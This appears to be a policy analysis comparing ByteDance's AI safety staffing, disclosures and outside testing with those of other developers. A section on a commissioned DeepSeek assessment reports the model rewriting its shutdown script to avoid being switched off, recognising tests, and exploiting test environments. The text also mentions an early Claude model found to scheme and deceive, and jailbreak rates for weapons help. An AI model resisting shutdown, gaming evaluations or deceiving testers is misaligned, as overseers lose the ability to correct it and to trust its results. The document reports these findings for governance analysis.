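China's network of AI safety institutions, CnAISDA, is unlikely to produce independent tests of ByteDance's models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, unlike the British and American government institutes, the network did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

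UK AISI has published a great deal, but it does not always identify developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the success rate on hour-long software tasks as over 40%, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The report's charts track the best result so far in each area, so UK AISI could have run every test on a Doubao model slightly behind the leader without changing the trend lines.

Public trackers with named results are more useful for comparing companies. Gray Swan has published 78 model reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026, it measured how often a single jailbreak attempt would get help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The five newest reports are all on OpenAI or Google models. A result for ByteDance's latest model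 on the same test would be more useful than all the Doubao scores from February, because it would be recent, cover a severe risk and allow a direct comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reviews what eight developers disclose about their tests for dangerous abilities. The eight include DeepSeek, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai) and Alibaba, but not ByteDance.

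### A fuller test of a rival's model

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which shows how much more outsiders can learn about a Chinese model when its developer pays for a thorough test. Concordia AI tested the model on cyber offence, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, both with and without guardrails (extra protections around a model). It compared the results with those of DeepSeek's previous version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but did not include a ByteDance model.

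The DeepSeek model could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might make certain laboratory work easier for people without the right training. A table of refusals does not show whether Doubao has similar capabilities or limits.

When Concordia AI used attacks that adapted to the model's replies, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. In the shutdown tests, the model without guardrails rewrote the script that would have switched it off, doing so in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were on.

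These results are a reason to be careful with Doubao's 4% failure rate under jailbreaks in *ForesightSafety Bench*. The tests used different questions, scoring and attacks, so they don't show that Doubao is ten times as robust as DeepSeek. A new outside test would probably be most useful if it measured how well Doubao resists adaptive attacks.

The shutdown figures should also be read cautiously, because Concordia AI found that the DeepSeek model often recognised when it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might treat the test as a game and behave worse. The DeepSeek model also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Concordia AI checked the logs for this, but a benchmark that reports only final scores could miss it.

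### Outdated versions

ByteDance has released successors to every model in the February benchmarks. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), its current Pro model for developers is Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro-260915, which dates from an update on 15 September 2026. ByteDance released Seed1.8, Seed2.0 and the original Seed2.1 between Seed1.6 and this model.

The old refusal rates may still be a rough guide, because ByteDance faces much the same content rules and has strong reasons to keep its refusals. They are a poor guide to cyber risk, which depends more on new abilities. ByteDance promotes Seed2.1 for multi-step tasks that use several tools, and a model that can set up software and run its own code could help an attacker far more than one that only answers questions.

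Tests of the chatbot app are also hard to interpret because users often cannot tell which model is answering. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a report from May 2026 in which Doubao changed its answer after a user wrongly challenged it, then apologised casually. This is a weakness in a chatbot that people ask for medical advice. But the report did not identify the model, so nobody can check whether the September update fixed the problem.

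### Who pays for the tests

The organisations best placed to test Chinese models also have interests in the industry. Concordia AI accepted payment from DeepSeek for its assessment and also offers consulting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models. CAICT runs the industry alliance that helps it recruit companies for testing, so it may be reluctant to embarrass them.

Concordia AI responds to the concern by saying that it agreed its fee in advance, whatever the result, and that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests and no right to review or veto the findings. These are sensible protections, and the unflattering shutdown result suggests that they worked. But the developer still decides whether to commission a test, and a company with a worrying model can choose not to.

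Outside tests matter more because developers publish few of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, including ByteDance, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

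ByteDance Seed's new safety department, announced in October 2026, plans to work publicly with outside researchers and third-party evaluators, according to 杨 (2026) in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*. Government guidance on agents from May 2026 also calls for third-party evaluation, so the plan is partly a response to official expectations. 郑 points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that ByteDance has not disclosed how outside tests would enter its release process or what would happen if one found a dangerous ability. Evaluators have little chance of delaying a model they receive only after launch, though they can still warn its users.

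## Safety staff, spending and disclosure compared with other developers

The Seed department that plans to work with outside evaluators is less than two months old. Before October 2026, Seed had a Responsible AI team but no publicly known unit for severe risks. Its Chinese competitors also increased their safety work that autumn, and several had more concrete results than Seed for particular models.

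### Seed's safety department

On 13 October The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported on a leaked internal email about a new ByteDance department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) and the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Both outlets also report that the Responsible AI team and some people from the Chat team are moving into it.

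The department will write specifications for how models should behave, run safety evaluations, carry out alignment training, build protective systems and monitor risks. OpenAI has published its own specification since 2024, which lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. Seed has not said whether it will publish its specifications.

Two of the department's subjects clearly go beyond content compliance. The department will try to keep agents within what their users intended and authorised, and it will work on the risk that advanced models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reported remit does not name cyberattacks, although Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* mentions misuse in general. Yicai Global also says the department will build "a comprehensive safety framework", which may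 mean internal procedures rather than a published framework like those the Seoul commitments require.

A day later, Seed confirmed the department's existence by advertising for staff on WeChat. *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says Seed wants ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The work includes safety training at different stages of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools that monitor and explain what a model does, and test environments for agents.

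The department has ten vacancies. ByteDance has not said how many people are transferring from the two existing teams, so the department's total size is unknown. The company has not published a budget either.

Seed promised the department computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. These could matter more than the ten new researchers, because training a large model several times to compare safety methods is very expensive. But "comparable" could mean equal per researcher or equal per team, and a small department would get far less if it means per researcher.

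OpenAI made a similar but more precise promise in July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received that share. Seed has not given a percentage, so even well-informed outsiders would have trouble showing that it had broken its promise.

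### Who could delay a launch

Because Yan's team is inside Seed, its safety researchers work beside the people training a model and can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. Wu can also order the two groups to cooperate. However, Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. If Yan wanted to delay a model and the team building it did not, Wu would settle the disagreement while having a strong interest in the launch.

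In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Such a committee may never use this power, but it lets safety staff raise concerns with someone above the managers who build the product. ByteDance has not said whether Yan can stop a launch or appeal to anyone above Wu.

Yan's department also has no obvious authority outside Seed, and other groups run the Doubao chatbot and sell the models to businesses. CAICT's warning that a small safety department can hardly change a large corporation could apply here. The department is better placed than Volcano Engine to influence how Seed trains its models, but it may have less say over the chatbot's filters or the phone assistant's permissions.

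The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a frontier laboratory and as a separate department, since Tencent and Alibaba already had bodies to govern AI safety. A company can also do good safety work in its ordinary training teams, so the new department mainly makes it easier to tell who is responsible for that work.

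### A second department with "safety" in its name

In August 2026, two months before the Seed announcement, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the department ranks alongside Seed, Douyin and Flow, which makes the Doubao app. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, heads the new department.

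Despite its name, the department's reported work is nearly all finding, synthesizing and cleaning data and setting standards for its quality. The department grew out of a global data team, formed in 2023, that had supported TikTok, Seed and Dola. Good data can make a model more accurate and keep banned material out of its training, but nothing in the report suggests that Wang's staff test models for dangerous abilities.

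The two departments may still need to work together. Removing certain technical papers from a model's training text is one way to make it less useful to someone planning a biological attack. Yan's researchers would probably know which papers to look for, but Wang's staff clean the data. ByteDance has not explained who would decide what to remove.

### Tencent's system card

Tencent had been no more open than ByteDance about frontier risk until November 2026, when it published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, risks and tests. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the card includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, and that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to do this.

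Tencent (2026) released Hy4 on 4 November and said that the weights and system cards would follow in the coming days. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). For an open model, the release of the weights matters more than the launch, because until then the model runs only on the developer's computers and the developer can still change or withdraw it.

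Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training to "defensive" content, Reuters reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026). The aim is a model that can help find and repair flaws but is less useful to attackers. The restriction probably reduces the model's offensive ability without removing it, because fixing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker would exploit it.

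In the press release that describes these precautions, Tencent also says that Hy4 can now operate a computer and is entering the "next stage" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Hy4 has already improved the system Tencent uses to train smaller models. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has been more cautious on the subject. Thorbecke quotes Tang as saying that guaranteeing safety "for all the world" will take international cooperation.

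### Zhipu's staged release and Moonshot's limits on Kimi

According to Thorbecke, Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Concordia AI was already covering the staged release on 10 September 2026.

The usual reason for staging a release is that releasing weights is irreversible. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without the developer's filters, train away its refusals and pass it on. If a developer first offers the model through its own service or to a limited group and finds that it is better at hacking than expected, the developer can still retrain it or keep the weights private.

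The protection a staged release gives depends on how the developer uses the time. A plan would be fairly convincing if it said in advance which result would stop the next stage and let an outsider check it. Without that, a staged release can become an ordinary release with a delay. Zhipu's reputation for safety comes partly from signing the Seoul commitments, which require thresholds of this kind, so setting one for GLM-5.3 would have been a good way to start meeting them.

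Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, instead reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Concordia AI covered this on 29 October under the heading "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

Limiting an ability gives some protection even when a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals. An attacker with the weights could try to train the ability back in, but this takes data, money and skill.

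A drawback of Moonshot's approach is that security engineers, who use the same abilities to test their employers' systems, may switch to a more capable model. Attackers may do the same if another developer offers one with weak safeguards. The measure works best if competitors take similar steps, and Tencent's restriction on training data a week later suggests that at least some of them were thinking similarly.

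ByteDance has not announced a comparable limit on a Doubao model. In the Seed2.0 model card, it presented breaking a simplified cipher as a coding achievement.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro for several severe risks, and some of the published results were unflattering. Such results are more informative than a developer's statement that it takes safety seriously. Their publication also weakens the excuse that commercial or political reasons prevent Chinese companies from releasing such material.

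Alibaba has disclosed less about dangerous abilities. AI Safety in China noted in 2025 that the company had published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and tools for screening content. According to Thorbecke, by December 2026 Alibaba had also introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed makes it easier to control, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to do so, because customers can't download its best product for free.

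Thorbecke does not name ByteDance among the companies getting more serious about safety, though the column appeared seven weeks after the news of Seed's department. One likely reason is that the five companies the column names had changed, tested or documented a particular model, while ByteDance had so far announced a team.

ByteDance publishes little about what its models can do. Its leading Doubao models are closed, but that doesn't explain the lack of disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their leading models closed and both publish system cards. Keeping the models closed does give ByteDance less need for a staged release and lets it tighten a filter after launch. Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all release weights, so they have to settle more questions before release.

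### Nine developers side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. These frameworks can affect how a company releases a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so it applied the stricter protections its framework called for in that case.

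Anthropic also disclosed in its system card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived too readily, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had since trained the model further. ByteDance has published nothing similar about a Doubao model, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has ever advised ByteDance against releasing one.

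The table is current as of early December 2026. "Not disclosed" means that no public statement had been found by then. The dates for the last three developers refer to well-documented examples, some more than a year old, which may not be their latest work.

| Developer | Published safety framework | Dangerous-capability results at release | Outside testing before release | Named safety lead | Stated staff or budget | Incident reports |
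|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; outside testing planned, October 2026 | Yan Lin, October 2026 | Ten vacancies, October 2026 | Confirmed intern's interference, October 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tencent | Not disclosed | Hy4 system card, November 2026, after launch | Outside results in Hy4 card, November 2026; test dates not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
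| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | V4 Pro assessment, 2026; timing unclear | Concordia AI, 2026; timing unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Zhipu | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Security reviews of GLM-5.3, autumn 2026; reviewers not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
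| Anthropic | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Jared Kaplan, October 2024 | Not disclosed | Report on hackers using Claude, November 2025 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Johannes Heidecke, 2025 | 20% of computing power for one team, July 2023 | Reports on misuse since February 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Anca Dragan, 2024 | Not disclosed | Google report on misuse, January 2025 |

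The clearest difference is in the first column, where all three developers at the bottom of the table have a framework and none is known for the six Chinese companies. Writing a framework costs little compared with a training run, so cost can't be the main obstacle.

The staff and budget column is the least useful. None of the nine developers is known to publish its total safety spending, and totals would be hard to compare anyway, because one company might count the engineers who build content filters while another might count only researchers who study deception. ByteDance probably spends less than Anthropic on frontier risk, but the figures needed to prove this are not available.

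None of the table's six headings covers Moonshot's limits on Kimi's cyber abilities, though these may have reduced risk more than some published documents did. A developer could also fill every column and still release an unsafe model.

Developers' incident reports differ in both number and kind. The American reports mostly describe people misusing a model, such as a hacking group that Anthropic said was backed by the Chinese state. ByteDance's only report confirmed that an intern had interfered with a training project, and it came after accounts of the incident had spread online. For agents, the most valuable reports would cover cases where a model exceeded its instructions unprompted.

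*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving very advanced AI. The two governments can share only what they know, and they depend largely on companies to tell them about incidents.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade AI companies on safety is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The institute's staff gather public documents and send companies a questionnaire. For the December 2025 edition, they collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in each area, and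 the institute combined the grades.

The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

ByteDance was not among the eight companies the institute assessed, so its missing grade should not be read as an F or as a sign that the panel looked and found nothing. The omission is odd because ByteDance runs China's most popular chatbot. It also spares the company some pressure, since journalists have no grade to ask it about, as they do with Alibaba's D.

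ByteDance would probably have scored close to the other Chinese companies, based on what it had published by then. It had no known framework or dangerous-capability results, and both count heavily in an index that relies so much on disclosure. It might have scored better on current harms, because Chinese rules had already forced it to work on some of them. Seed's new department would improve its governance score in a later edition, though much less than a published framework would.

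The index is also a harder test for Chinese companies in one respect. When the institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in the July 2025 edition, it acknowledged that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies already faced regulation of advanced AI, and so relied less on governing themselves. A low grade may therefore partly reflect a company's reliance on government regulation rather than self-governance.

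### Moderators, papers and silence

ByteDance's trust and safety workforce, which does a different kind of safety work, is far larger than the ten vacancies at Seed. In January 2024 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Senate that TikTok had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff and expected to spend over $2 billion on the work that year.

Moderators decide whether videos break the rules, usually by comparing them with a written policy, while a frontier-risk researcher might spend months working out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Even 40,000 moderators can't establish whether Doubao would help someone culture a pathogen. Some of their experience does apply to model safety, particularly on child safety, fraud and self-harm, and their decisions can provide examples for training filters.

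Research papers are also a poor measure of spending. AgentArmor has nine authors, but that doesn't show how long they worked on it or how much computing power they used. Companies also keep some work secret, especially when it would explain how to get around their defences. A long list of publications shows that a company employs capable people and lets them publish, but not whether anyone uses the results before a launch.

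The lack of published results is harder to interpret, because ByteDance may well have tested whether its models could help people develop weapons and kept the results private. Detailed biology results could help people who want to cause harm, and a Chinese company might also worry about how foreign governments would use an admission that its models are good at hacking. Neither concern would prevent ByteDance from publishing a short statement of what it tested and who checked the results.

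Seed published poor scores for factual accuracy in the Seed2.0 model card, so it is willing to disclose some weaknesses, and embarrassment does not seem to fully explain why it has published so few dangerous-capability results. Before October 2026, Seed may have had few such results worth publishing because testing for dangerous capabilities was nobody's main job. If so, the next few model cards should start to include more of them.

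Sometimes only insiders can resolve such questions. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's safety team had not received its computing power because people familiar with the matter told reporters. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese legal experts added whistleblower protection to their draft AI law in 2025, but the draft is only a proposal. Without such protection, Seed's employees would take a considerable risk if they revealed that Yan's department had been refused its share of computing power.

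### Legal compliance and voluntary effort

Critics argue that Chinese companies build safety systems to satisfy the regulator and do no more than the rules require. Much of ByteDance's record supports this view. Its white paper describes political controls in detail, its model cards leave out weapons, and it closed Doubao's custom agents on the day new rules took effect.

Seed's new department could also reflect what regulators and corporate customers want. Concordia AI reported that by 10 September 2026 the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks. That same month, TC260 warned in its new governance framework about agents that act without permission. Seed's department, which covers agents and biological risks, followed in October. Seed also says in its recruitment post that safety will determine whether models "can be deployed at scale", a message that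 would appeal to a regulator or a corporate customer.

The timing suggests that Seed's managers were responding to the regulator, but they could also have been responding to competitors and to a real concern about the risks. Seed's agents had become much more capable during 2026, and American laboratories had worked on the same risks for years. The department's name includes the word "Preparedness", which is also OpenAI's name for its programme on severe risks.

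One reply to the critics is that legal compliance often gets results. After the labelling failures of April 2026, regulators could order corrections and penalise ByteDance's staff. Nobody outside a company can enforce a voluntary framework this way. Chinese rules also apply whether or not a company is interested in safety. They require a public chatbot to pass an assessment before launch, and since November 2025 they have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours.

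Voluntary frameworks have weaknesses by comparison. A company can rewrite its own framework, and OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company can also miss its own deadlines. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card some weeks later. British politicians criticised the delay as a breach of Google's Seoul commitments, but the company was not fined.

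A binding rule helps only with the problems it covers. Chinese law requires ByteDance to label videos and keep banned material out of answers, but does not yet require it to test whether a model would resist being switched off. A voluntary framework can cover such a risk years before legislators agree on a test. ByteDance faces no binding test for frontier risks and has published no framework of its own, so on these risks it compares less favourably with other developers than the general argument for regulation suggests.

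The difference between China's legal requirements and American developers' voluntary commitments is also shrinking. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It mostly makes existing voluntary practices compulsory. Companies can still choose their own thresholds, but they now face legal risk if they keep them secret or ignore them.

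China may approach the same point from the other direction, by adding severe risks to its existing compulsory assessments. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for AI models. Its subjects include data leaks and hallucinations, so it seems closer to the present standard than to a test for dangerous abilities. It could still make companies easier to compare if the authorities publish results that name them. ChinAI points out that CAICT has kept most of its own results anonymous.

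Political support for a stricter test is mixed. Lee notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", and neither government agreed to slow down at the September summit. Thorbecke argues that Beijing nevertheless has little reason to tolerate autonomous systems that could threaten the Party's control. This could plausibly motivate rules on loss of control, though they might protect the state better than they protect users.

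Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. If it applies to development as well as release, it could cover models that Seed keeps for its own researchers, which the Interim Measures exempt. Yan's department would then be accountable to someone outside ByteDance before a model was released to the public.
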